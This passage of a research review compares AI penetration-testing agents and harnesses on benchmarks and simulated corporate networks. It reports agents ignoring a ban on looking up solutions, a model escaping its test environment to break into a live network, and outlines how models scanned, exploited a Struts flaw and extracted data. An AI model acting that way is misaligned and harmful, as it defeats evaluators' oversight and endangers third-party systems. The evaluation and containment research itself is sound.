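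Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results from v2 in *MazeRunner*. They gave it ten Hack The Box machines released between February and April 2026, a limit of 20 million tokens per machine, and instructions not to look up solutions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, v2 completed 54 of 149 subtasks, or 36.2%. Claude Code, without any of v2's additions, completed 51, and neither system gained full control of any machine.

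Li and colleagues blame leaked solutions for v2's higher published scores. They argue that Deng and colleagues considered only the release dates of official solutions, although the agent could search the web for unofficial ones. In Li and colleagues' own tests, v2 and Claude Code sometimes ignored the ban on looking up solutions, and at least two cases showed clear evidence of leakage.

Leakage is a serious possibility, but the two tests also used different machines and models. The software may have differed too, since Li and colleagues describe v2 as an extension of Claude Code that creates sub-agents, while Deng and colleagues describe a single agent. Li and colleagues also have a competing system to promote, MazeRunner, which uses a separate agent to review each failure and completed 71 subtasks in the same test.

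### Do planning failures depend on the model?

Deng and colleagues attribute planning failures to one root cause, the inability to judge a task's difficulty while working on it, and describe it as largely independent of the model. They did not break down the 200 failures by model, so their labels cannot show that independence. They also invented the categories, helped define planning failures as those that better tools cannot fix, and built the remedy. They do not report whether the two researchers knew which explanation the team favoured, or how often the two agreed before discussing their labels.

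The paper's introduction reports that adding difficulty estimates cut the rate of planning failures from 58% to 27% and left tool failures unchanged. This would be the most direct evidence for the paper's explanation, but the paper does not describe the experiment or say which systems and models it involved. The improvement in v2's scores is weaker evidence, because better search and memory could raise them even if the lack of difficulty estimates did not cause the earlier failures.

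One of PentestGPT v2's failures could count as either a planning failure or a tool failure. The only benchmark machine it did not capture, PlayerTwo, uses a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent tried three times and then abandoned the route. Deng and colleagues call this a planning failure that no tool can fix, because solving it would take creativity. But the agent also lacked knowledge, which their scheme counts as a tool failure.

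Li and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by labelling the errors in 56 runs that had not gained full control of a machine, allowing more than one label per run. They found planning errors in 14 of 28 Sonnet runs and 15 of 28 DeepSeek runs. This supports the claim that planning failures do not depend on the model, but the two models were about equally capable in these tests. The harness made a bigger difference: planning errors appeared in 5 of 17 runs for MazeRunner, 11 of 20 for Claude Code and 13 of 19 for PentestGPT v2. PentestGPT v2 had the highest rate even though its planner is meant to prevent these errors, but here too the people applying the labels had built one of the systems.

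Planning failures also occur with much stronger models. Lovelace and colleagues ran a newer autonomous version of PentestGPT with Claude Opus 5 on a long Hack The Box machine called Enigma. In each of three runs, the agent used all 60 of its planning decisions without gaining a foothold. It created between 56 and 59 tasks per run, nearly all to examine and test the same two services. It made no exploitation attempts in two of the runs and four in the third.

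The agent never repeated a task with the same objective, so forgetting was not the cause. It kept dividing the work into smaller pieces instead of committing to an attack. A harness that makes the model choose one small task at a time may encourage this, so the model may not be entirely at fault.

Other evidence suggests that the model does matter. With GPT-4o, none of the four general-purpose systems captured a GOAD host. With Opus 4.5 and extended reasoning, three of them captured two hosts each and AutoPT captured one. If most failures on GOAD are planning failures, better models seem to have prevented some of them without any change to the harness, although they may also have made fewer tool errors.

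Peng and colleagues found a planning problem specific to GPT-5.2. In a harness that allowed 100 turns, the model sometimes stopped exploring after about 20 and began to summarise its work. The harness treated any turn without a tool call as the end of the task, so this habit hurt the model's performance. Opus 4.6 scored 99 points in that harness, against 55 for GPT-5.2.

The most direct test changes only the planning model. *Pen-Strategist* (2026) describes such an experiment, which replaced the planning model in PentestGPT, VulnBot and a third system with one trained specifically to form attack strategies. The experiment compared this model with GPT-5 on six Hack The Box machines, with three runs on each machine. He and colleagues list an average improvement of 47.5% in task completion for the trained model. Some of that gain may come from knowledge of attacks that the model learned in training,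 which would count as fixing tool failures under Deng and colleagues' scheme.

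## Newer models attacking test networks with standard tools

In January 2026, Anthropic published a comparison that shows how much of Incalmo's work a newer model could do itself. Anthropic tested three set-ups on the copy of the Equifax network: Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a shell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Incalmo, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a shell. The shell ran on Kali Linux, so the agents had the usual security programs but nothing written for this network.

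### The Equifax copy, phase by phase

The agent first had to find its targets. With a shell, 3.5 Sonnet searched the files on the machine it was working from, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the target network. With Incalmo, it got the list of targets within seconds from a single command. Sonnet 4.5 chose a scanning program, set the options and read the output itself, which took about two minutes.

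Sonnet 4.5 next had to find a weakness and a way to exploit it, both of which Incalmo's library had supplied for 3.5 Sonnet. It recognised one of the services as a demonstration program for Apache Struts, a framework for building websites, and recalled a critical Struts flaw from 2017, the one attackers used in the real Equifax breach. It wrote the attack code without looking anything up and gained the same level of access as Incalmo's prewritten attack.

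The last phase was reaching the databases. Incalmo had searched for credentials, logged in and made the transfers for 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet 4.5 found the login keys by running its own commands on the server. It could not reach the databases directly from its own machine, so it passed its commands through the web server.

Anthropic's phase-by-phase account lists at least two database files taken in this run. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that Sonnet 4.5 can copy out all the simulated personal data. Both can be true if the account gives only a minimum.

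Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials on the Equifax copy. With so few trials, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Both successes depended on a well-documented, years-old flaw, and nobody defended the network. On five of the nine networks Anthropic tested, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

Anthropic infers from the Incalmo result that 3.5 Sonnet already had the strategic reasoning for the attack but lacked the technical knowledge and the ability to solve problems unaided. The claim about strategic reasoning is doubtful, because Singer and colleagues' fixed scripts, which do no reasoning, took all the data from the same kind of network.

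The shell run is also weak evidence about 3.5 Sonnet's technical knowledge. Anthropic says the model was entirely unable to write the attack code, but the run ended before the model had found anything to attack. Its first mistake was not scanning the network. Incalmo includes scanning among only five commands, which makes the right first step easier to identify as well as to carry out. A more explicit instruction might have helped 3.5 Sonnet get further with a shell, much as one added sentence helped Gemini 1.5 Flash in Project Naptime.

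### Cochise, a harness of 630 lines

Sonnet 4.5 needed no hacking toolkit on some networks, but it still needed a harness to run its commands and keep track of the work. Happe and Cito (2026) present a deliberately small harness in *Cochise*. They built it at TU Wien as a baseline for comparing models and more elaborate designs, and they do not claim it is the best hacking agent available.

Cochise's core is 630 lines of Python. By Happe and Cito's count, Incalmo's core has 4,902 lines and PentestGPT's has 1,822, not counting the Claude Code software that PentestGPT runs on. Cochise gives the model no special attack tools. It connects to a Kali Linux machine already inside the target network, runs whatever commands the model writes, and returns the output.

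Cochise's code is short, but it is more than a simple loop. A planner keeps a written task tree, like the original PentestGPT's, and gives each task to a new executor, as D-CIPHER's planner does. The planner and executors can save findings and captured accounts to a separate store, so these remain available after Cochise discards an executor.

Happe and Cito tested Cochise on GOAD, the practice Windows network that Deng and colleagues had used. GOAD's machines belong to three domains, which are groups of accounts and computers under common administration. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 each had five runs. Both models captured at least one domain in every run, and each captured all three in three of its five.

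Opus 4.7 took over an average of 38 accounts an hour, while Gemini 3 Flash took over 16, though both rates varied greatly between runs. Opus cost $21.35 an hour and Gemini $1.75. Happe and Cito emphasise this twelvefold difference in hourly cost, but because Opus also took over more accounts an hour, its cost per account was only about seven times Gemini's ($0.74 against $0.11).

These results are much better than the February ones, in which Deng and colleagues credited an earlier version of Cochise, also running on Gemini 3 Flash, with capturing two of GOAD's five machines. Deng and colleagues counted machines while Happe and Cito counted domains, but this difference explains little of the improvement. Someone who controls a Windows domain can normally control every computer in it, so capturing all three domains amounts to capturing all five machines.

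Luck is also an unlikely explanation. The February figure was the best of three trials. If each trial had a 60% chance of complete success, the rate in the later runs, all three would have fallen short only about 6% of the time. However, the 60% figure comes from just five runs.

The remaining possible explanations are changes to the software or the test conditions. Happe and Cito confirm that the February test used an earlier version of Cochise, but they do not list what they changed afterwards. The instructions, the time allowed or the preview version of Gemini may also have differed. Happe and Cito were concerned by how much off-the-shelf models had improved since their first study of the subject, but a general improvement in models cannot easily explain why nominally the same model produced different results.

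GOAD is now too easy to measure much further progress. Happe and Cito compare it to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company, with common Windows weaknesses and no barriers between machines. They recommend harder networks with fewer flaws, several layers or active defenders.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a series of progressively harder test networks, called ranges. An early one, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes the network as having around 20 machines in four subnetworks. The agent starts without credentials and must reach a protected database. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates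 a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on these ranges. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that this Anthropic model was the first to complete The Last Ones, in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI cautions that this is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers that come earlier in the attack.

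OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. The Decoder reports that it completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs, while AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports three of ten without explaining the difference. The same post reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten runs and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The newer version kept the same name, so scores need to be reported with the model version as well as the harness.

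Later models went further, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GLM-5.2, whose weights are publicly available, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which put open models about seven months behind the leading closed ones.

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no attack route planted by its designers. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separate Windows networks, one each for the company's general business, its administrators and its research. According to the article, internal traffic is encrypted or signed, and the machines have automatic protection. The agent had to gain administrative control of the research network. In December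 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had done so in every completed run.

| Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower | None |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | None |
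| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost about $168, and its quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the public would not get the same results from the released versions.

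Several features made the range easier than a real company of its type. It had automatic protection but no security staff responding to alarms. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature did not work well inside the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal services before they had broken into any machine. The models started without credentials, but AISI treats the runs as attacks by someone who already has a foothold.

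The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. That gave the agents less to search but also fewer ways to break in. Without internet access, they could not look up a solution or download tools.

### The tools and harness behind the results

AISI has only partly described its harness. AISI (2024) described agents that could use a Python interpreter and a shell, and could edit files. For harder capture-the-flag challenges, it used a custom harness with specialised software, meant to recreate the tools human players have. This description came two years before the range results, and the set-up may have changed since.

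AISI's 2026 posts on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower give the token budget but do not list the agents' tools. One post mentions "a simple agent scaffold", but in reference to AISI's short, self-contained tasks. AISI may have used a similar scaffold on the ranges, though the posts do not confirm it.

Zorz reports that the agents in the Zero Energy set-up started on a Kali Linux machine, with the objective and no further guidance. As they worked, they built or repaired their own tools and designed experiments to learn how the protected services behaved.

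This greatly reduces the importance of the tools an agent starts with. A strong model can use a shell to build whatever else the task requires, though a weak model can do much less with one. The Astra models, for example, could develop software for a problem that nobody had planted. A model restricted to Incalmo's five orders could not have done the same, because the interface would not have allowed it.

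### Token budgets

A strong model also needs enough tokens to finish. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy and took 15.4 hours. The 2.5 million token limit that AISI uses on its short tasks would have ended the median run less than 4% of the way through.

AISI keeps the lower limit on short tasks so that it can compare models over time. It estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes, but it applies only to similar tasks run with the same harness and limit. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate an estimate. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks within the limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

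On The Last Ones, models kept making progress up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects they would have gone further with more. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

AISI looked at 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. Tasks that take people longer generally needed more tokens. Each increase in the token budget therefore lets agents solve another group of harder tasks, so a benchmark score can keep rising smoothly with no change to the model. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only on capture-the-flag and software tasks.

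The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do. The benefit is greatest when an agent can check its own work, for example by testing an exploit. On a set of medical questions, where agents could not check their answers, every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

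This fits the Naptime results, where repeated attempts helped much more once the model had a debugger. It also means that a low limit understates a new model's ability more than an old one's, so a test with a small fixed budget may hide some of the progress between them.

A harness that sends the model a long history at every turn uses up the token budget faster than one that sends a short summary. Two agents with the same model and the same budget of 100 million tokens could therefore take very different numbers of actions.

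### Will specialised harnesses become unnecessary?

Happe and Cito ask whether hacking harnesses are a temporary product of weak models or a permanent part of the field. In their own research, complicated early harnesses gave way to simpler ones as models improved. If a model can soon do what a harness does today without it, building the harness brings only a short-lived benefit.

The results on networks support this view. Sonnet 4.5 itself did the work that Incalmo had done on the copy of the Equifax network, and the Astra models solved a much harder range from an ordinary Kali machine. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 with a raw shell did about as well as the older penetration-testing systems.

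But success with standard tools shows only that the task didn't require a specialised harness, which might still have improved the results. With GPT-5.2, for instance, PentestGPT v2 did much better than the raw shell. AISI acknowledges that better scaffolding could improve on its Zero Energy results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run, so better scaffolding could only reduce its time or cost. GPT-5.6 Sol would be a better model for testing whether scaffolding helps, because it failed every time and AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or a different prompt.

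Some evidence also suggests that a very simple harness can fail on long tasks. In pilot runs on GOAD, Happe and Cito tried mini-SWE-agent, which has no system for managing long histories. It broke into a first machine but did not go on to a multi-stage attack. They call this an observation about one model and one harness at one time. Still, the history of a 15-hour run will normally exceed the model's context, so either the harness or the model has to select what to keep.

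The case for a specialised harness is clearest for small models. Happe and Cito expect demand for small models to grow because many organisations want to keep their data private or avoid depending on foreign suppliers. The savings can also be large. The Decoder reports that a 100-million-token range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At $1.19 a run, an attacker could afford many failed runs, or a lot of engineering to prevent them.

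A test by the consulting firm Booz Allen suggests how much that engineering might achieve. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that each model issued commands one at a time from its own machine, with no supporting software. Half of the score was for finding flaws in compiled programs and half for progress through a defended Windows network, which the firm judged from the network's own records. Only Claude Mythos could take control of the network without first being given a stolen credential. When the firm then gave the 15th-ranked model an attack harness, that model matched Mythos.

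Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that testing models in isolation considerably understates the risk, and that the complete system of model, harness and tools is what matters. The result for the 15th model is striking, but it is only one model, and the result's meaning depends on what the harness contained. If ready-made attacks in the harness accounted for most of the model's success, the model did not become as good a hacker as Mythos, though the combination of model and harness may be just as dangerous. Booz Allen sells services in AI attack and defence, and it uses its findings to argue for faster American investment in that field.

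*OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) similarly cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model found vulnerabilities just as well but needed more scaffolding.

A high-level interface may also save tokens, even for a model that could work out every command itself, because larger actions leave it less to write and less output to read. Incalmo's attacks with Sonnet 4 used a tiny fraction of AISI's 100 million tokens, but the networks and goals differ too much for that ratio to show how much the interface saved.

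Happe and Cito's other arguments for harnesses, such as record-keeping, have little to do with success rates. Cochise saves every prompt, reply, command and result, and labels each model call with its purpose, so researchers can work out, for instance, what share of the budget went on revising the plan. Happe and Cito have also released their logs so people without the hardware to run GOAD can study the attacks.

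A harness can also help contain an agent. Cochise keeps its code and records on a separate computer from the one where the agent's commands run, so the agent cannot change its instructions or edit the record of what it did. Only that separate computer needs a connection to the model's provider, so the test network can stay offline. A harness can also block certain actions or hold them until a person approves.

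Precautions such as logging and containment matter more as models improve. Booz Allen describes an incident in July 2026 in which a model found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Cochise provides logging and containment while leaving the model with an ordinary shell, so neither precaution requires a library of attacks or a special set of hacking commands.

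## Program maps for finding bugs in a production codebase

An agent can do much of the work of finding flaws in source code with a shell that opens files. Its harness can still help by choosing which files it examines and describing how they fit into the rest of the program. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested how much this information helps different models. They used a working product whose flaws nobody had published, so the models were unlikely to have learned the answers in training.

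The product, which goes by the pseudonym Conduit to protect its users, is a gateway that passes requests to language models from several providers. Its source code is public, so the tested models may have been trained on it.

### Scanning, investigating and rechecking

Galea Curmi and Wilde used DeepSec, an open-source harness from the web-hosting company Vercel. An ordinary program first scans the code for text patterns that suggest security-sensitive work. In Conduit, it selected about 150 files. An agent then investigates these files in batches and reports possible flaws, each with a severity label. The same model rechecks every report in a new session and discards those it considers false. Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* estimates that roughly 10% to 20% of the tool's findings are false.

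Galea Curmi and Wilde added further checks, because a model's approval of its own report is weak evidence. They merged reports that described the same flaw in different words. A model from another developer then reviewed each new finding, and they counted the finding only if a demonstration of the flaw worked on an isolated copy of the code.

In the first of two experiments, each of 24 configurations (a model paired with particular agent software) searched Conduit twice with the same detailed prompt. In the second, four models searched it under eight conditions, again twice each. The conditions differed only in the investigation stage.

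### What a call graph adds

A call graph maps which functions in a program call which others. In *Trailmark turns code into graphs* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes its tool for building these maps. A user can look up the functions that call a given function, the functions it calls, and the paths between any two points. This helps the user find out whether untrusted input can reach a piece of code and how much other code depends on it. In libhydrogen, a small encryption library, the map showed that every cryptographic operation relies on a single function.

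One confirmed flaw in Conduit shows why this could matter. It let a user make the gateway send a request, with the provider's credentials attached, to the wrong server. The checks meant to prevent this were in several parts of the program, and one outdated route skipped some of them. An agent that read only one function could easily miss the problem.

Many vulnerable functions seem impossible to judge without evidence from elsewhere in the program. *Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this to be true of 99 of 138 such functions from real software (71.7%). However, a language model made that assessment after seeing a summary of each flaw.

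Supplying the missing code does not always help. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, added the source code of neighbouring functions to the prompts of four models and found no consistent improvement. GPT-4.1 Mini recognised 74% of the vulnerable functions when shown only the function itself, and 54% when also shown the functions it called. Every function in the test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%, and the test could not measure whether the extra code prevents false alarms.

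The form of the information a model gets may matter more than the amount. *Representation Matters* (Stoltman, Tang and Cai, 2026) tested a model on 107 functions, about half of them safe. The model judged 53.5% correctly from the source code, little better than guessing, and 83.2% from two graphs of the code's structure combined. Adding the source code to the graphs often lowered the score. These graphs describe the inside of one function, while a call graph shows how functions connect, but both replace long code with a short summary.

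Galea Curmi and Wilde used CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, to produce their main graph for Conduit. The harness added a summary to the prompt for each batch of files. These summaries averaged about 2,400 tokens and listed the places where requests enter the program, the calls between functions, the data an attacker could control, and the sensitive operations that data might reach.

### Severity-weighted results

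The four models in the second experiment were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the coding company Cursor's Composer-2.5, and two models with publicly available weights, GLM-5.1 and Google's small Gemma-4-31B. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave each confirmed flaw two to five points, depending on severity. The table shows the average score of two runs.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt and CodeQL graph | Gain |
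|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 54.0 | 100.5 | 46.5 (86%) |
| GLM-5.1 | 118.0 | 160.5 | 42.5 (36%) |
| Composer-2.5 | 258.5 | 309.0 | 50.5 (20%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 305.5 | 311.5 | 6.0 (2%) |

The first three models gained about the same number of points, and GPT-5.5 hardly improved at all. This is a more cautious reading than Galea Curmi and Wilde's conclusion that the benefit declines steadily as models become more capable. The percentage gains do decline steadily, but Gemma's is the largest mainly because its starting score was the lowest.

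GPT-5.5 found an average of 80 flaws in both conditions, probably because it could already work out from the code much of what the graph contained. It had not run out of flaws to find, since all the models in the first experiment together found 265.

The severity labels are also uncertain. The models initially assigned them, and according to Galea Curmi and Wilde, software maintainers usually consider such labels too high. But the unweighted counts show much the same pattern.

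### Separating the prompt from the graph

The comparison above changes two things at once. The minimal prompt is a short request to review the code for vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt tells the model to think like an attacker, defines the severity levels, lists about 27 kinds of flaw, and explains which protections to look for before reporting a flaw. The next table gives the average number of confirmed security flaws per run for each of the eight conditions. Every condition after the first uses the engineered prompt.

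| Condition | GPT-5.5 | Composer-2.5 | GLM-5.1 | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal prompt | 80.0 | 72.5 | 30.5 | 13.0 |
| Engineered prompt only | 86.5 | 91.5 | 71.5 | 21.0 |
| + CodeQL graph | 80.0 | 87.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 |
| + Trailmark graph | 91.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 23.0 |
| + Trailmark graph, mostly on demand | 77.5 | 71.0 | 35.0 | 17.0 |
| + hints about inputs and sensitive operations | 86.0 | 67.0 | 35.5 | 18.0 |
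| + documentation and settings files | 84.0 | 69.0 | 31.5 | 17.5 |
| + Trailmark graph, hints and files | 83.5 | 77.5 | 32.0 | 22.5 |

The engineered prompt alone improved all four models. Adding the CodeQL graph to that prompt helped only Gemma, which found 4.5 more flaws. GPT-5.5 found 6.5 fewer, Composer found 4.5 fewer, and GLM found 29.5 fewer.

For GLM and Composer, the runs with only the engineered prompt, which Galea Curmi and Wilde reused from the first experiment, may not be comparable with the rest. These runs cost $70.80 each with GLM, compared with $24.10 with the CodeQL graph and $13 to $15 in the other conditions. With Composer, they cost about four times as much as the CodeQL runs. The agents may have done more work in the more expensive runs.

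GLM's other scores support this. With any kind of added context, it found between 31.5 and 42 flaws, close to the 30.5 it found with the minimal prompt. It seems unlikely that six additions would each cancel most of the benefit of a good prompt. If something else about the reused runs raised their scores, the table overstates both the prompt's benefit to GLM and the graph's harm.

The CodeQL graph can also be compared with the condition that supplied documentation and settings files, which used the same prompt and did not reuse earlier runs. With the graph, Composer found 18 more flaws than in that condition, GLM 10.5 more and Gemma 8 more, while GPT-5.5 found 4 fewer. This supports the view that the graph helps the three weaker models, although the documentation may have distracted them and made the graph look better.

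However, the pattern depends on which program draws the graph. With Trailmark's graph, GPT-5.5 found 91 flaws, its best result in any condition and 11 more than with the minimal prompt. GLM and Gemma each gained 10, and Composer gained only one. CodeQL's summary covered 87.5% of the selected files and Trailmark's covered 69.4%, and the two shared fewer than a third of their facts. Galea Curmi and Wilde's conclusion therefore depends on their choice of CodeQL as the main graph, although they made that choice in advance and not to suit the conclusion.

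Two runs per condition are also very few. GLM found 29 flaws in one run with the CodeQL graph and 55 in the other. The lower count is below the 36 it found in one run with the minimal prompt. The graph's benefit is clearest for Gemma, whose results are more consistent. It found 26 and 25 flaws with the graph, 19 and 23 with the engineered prompt alone, and 16 and 10 with the minimal prompt.

The four models also used different agent software. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex and Composer ran in Cursor's agent, while GLM and Gemma had only a basic shell agent. The graph may have helped GLM and Gemma partly because their agent software gave them less support.

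Galea Curmi and Wilde repeated the main comparison on 21 C and C++ files from CyberGym, each with a known flaw. Composer went from finding 17 of the flaws to 19, GPT-5.5 from 14 to 15, GLM from 8 to 10 and Gemma from 4 to 5. All four models improved, but gains of one or two flaws are weak evidence of which models benefit most. The flaws were also public, so the models' training data may have included information about them.

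### A graph the model can query

In one condition, the harness supplied only a small part of the Trailmark graph, and the agent could request more with a query tool. All four models found fewer flaws this way than when they received the Trailmark summary at the start, even though this setup should keep irrelevant facts out of the context.

The logs record tool use in all 70 of GPT-5.5's batches and in 55 of GLM's 70, though GLM mostly asked for broad overviews. Composer's logs did not record whether it used the tool. Gemma tried it in only six of 64 batches, and some of those requests were malformed, so its result is weak evidence about whether the answers would have helped. Naptime's code browser and other tools had also done little for the weakest model.

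Training can change this. Li and colleagues, who studied the 138 vulnerable functions, trained a small seven-billion-parameter model to query a code graph. They tested it on pairs of functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, and counted a pair as correct only if the model judged both functions correctly. It got 37.8% of pairs right, compared with 27.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. They first had to train it on examples of successful investigations, because reinforcement learning could not teach the model to use a tool it never tried.

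### False reports and discarded flaws

The graph's effect on accuracy differed from its effect on the number of flaws found. Galea Curmi and Wilde define the false-report rate as the share of reports that passed the model's own recheck but that later reviewers rejected or could not confirm. For GPT-5.5, this rate fell from 10.0% with the minimal prompt to 5.3% with the engineered prompt and the CodeQL graph. Most of that improvement may come from the prompt, since the rate was 6.5% with the engineered prompt alone. The rate stayed at about 18% for Composer and about 33% for Gemma. GLM's rate rose from 13.3% to 29.4%, with roughly one extra false report for each extra flaw it found.

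False-report rates ranged from 5.5% to 34.5% across the 24 configurations in the first experiment. But a low rate can come from a strict recheck that also discards real findings. The August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest rate and kept only 77% of its real findings, counting both security flaws and ordinary bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol had a rate of 5.9% and kept 98%.

Galea Curmi and Wilde also ran the later checks on the discarded reports. Of 1,232 reports that the models had explicitly rejected, 680 were correct. Many of these duplicated findings that the models had kept elsewhere, so the rejections lost about 10% of all the genuine findings. An evaluation that stopped at the models' own rechecks would have missed those findings.

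### Different models, repeated runs and cost

The 48 runs of the first experiment uncovered 265 confirmed security flaws, and no configuration came close to finding them all. GLM-5.3 found the most, with 160 (60.4%) across its two runs. Thirty-eight flaws (14.3%) were each found by only one model. The true total must be higher than 265, since later work on the same code confirmed 65 security flaws or ordinary bugs that none of the 48 runs had reported.

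Some of this difference between models is probably due to chance. GLM-5.3 found 127 flaws in one run and 115 in the other, with only 82 in common. For most configurations, fewer than two-thirds of the flaws found in either run appeared in both. A flaw that only one model found might have turned up in another model's third or fourth run.

Other tests show how slowly repeated runs approach a complete list. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten identical scans with a small model, GPT-5 mini. On average, three runs found 75.8% of what the ten runs found in total, and five runs found 85.7%. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) scanned JavaScript code five times with each model. Of the 158 findings that a conventional scanner also reported, 134 appeared in all five runs, while 80 of the other 161 findings appeared in only one. The security company Snyk makes that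 scanner and recommends using it together with language models.

Low prices make repeated runs practical. On Conduit, GPT-5.5 found an average of 86.5 security flaws per run at $1.25 each. GPT-5.6 Luna found 105.5 at $0.11 each, and GLM-5.3-Flash found 93.5 at an estimated $0.05. Galea Curmi and Wilde warn that these cost figures mix actual charges with estimates from list prices, and they leave out the cost of the later checks. With a cheap model, those checks could easily cost more than the search.

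### Do weaker models gain more on other tasks?

Studies outside security differ on which models gain most from a harness. *LongHarness Bench* (2026) tests reasoning over long texts and compares each model's score without a harness to its best score across several harnesses. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 0% to 38.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 60% to 68%. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026), mid-ability models gained the most. On software repair, an improved harness added 19.3 percentage points for Qwen3-235B, 4.4 for the weaker Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. The weakest models often failed to follow the harness's instructions.

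Whether a more complex harness helps weaker or stronger models more can depend on the task. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a basic harness, mini-SWE-agent, with the more complex OpenCode, using ten models. On software repair, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. On writing entire programs, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. The paper suggests that repairs follow a fairly fixed routine that strong models already know, while open-ended work gives them more opportunity to use a complex harness.

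Finding flaws in a large codebase is also open-ended, so by this reasoning more elaborate tools might have helped GPT-5.5. A graph summary adds facts to the prompt but doesn't give the model a new way to work.

### Harness and reasoning effort in SWE-Test

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) changes the whole harness and measures one part of bug-finding. It gives an agent the source code of a real C or C++ program and asks for an input that makes the program take a particular branch, one of two paths the code can follow at a given point. A fuzzer has already reached each branch, so a solution always exists. Agents attempt the 60 tasks with or without a tool that shows how close an input came to reaching the branch.

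Five models attempted the tasks in both Claude Code and Terminus 2, a general-purpose harness. The table shows their success rates with the feedback tool.

| Model | Terminus 2 | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.7% | 35.0% | 14.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | 41.7% | 31.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.7% | 35.0% | 31.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.7% | 23.3% | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.0% | 30.0% | 30.0 |

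Like the Conduit study, these results show that the harness matters and that its effect varies between models, but they do not show weaker models gaining more. The newer GLM-5.2 scored higher than GLM-5.1 in both harnesses and also gained more from Claude Code. DeepSeek had the best score in Terminus 2 and gained the least, but the other four models show no clear trend.

Each model attempted each task only once, and the success rates exclude attempts that produced no score. Kimi's 3.7% in Terminus 2 is a single success, so only 27 of its 60 attempts received a score. The gaps for most models are still too large to attribute to chance.

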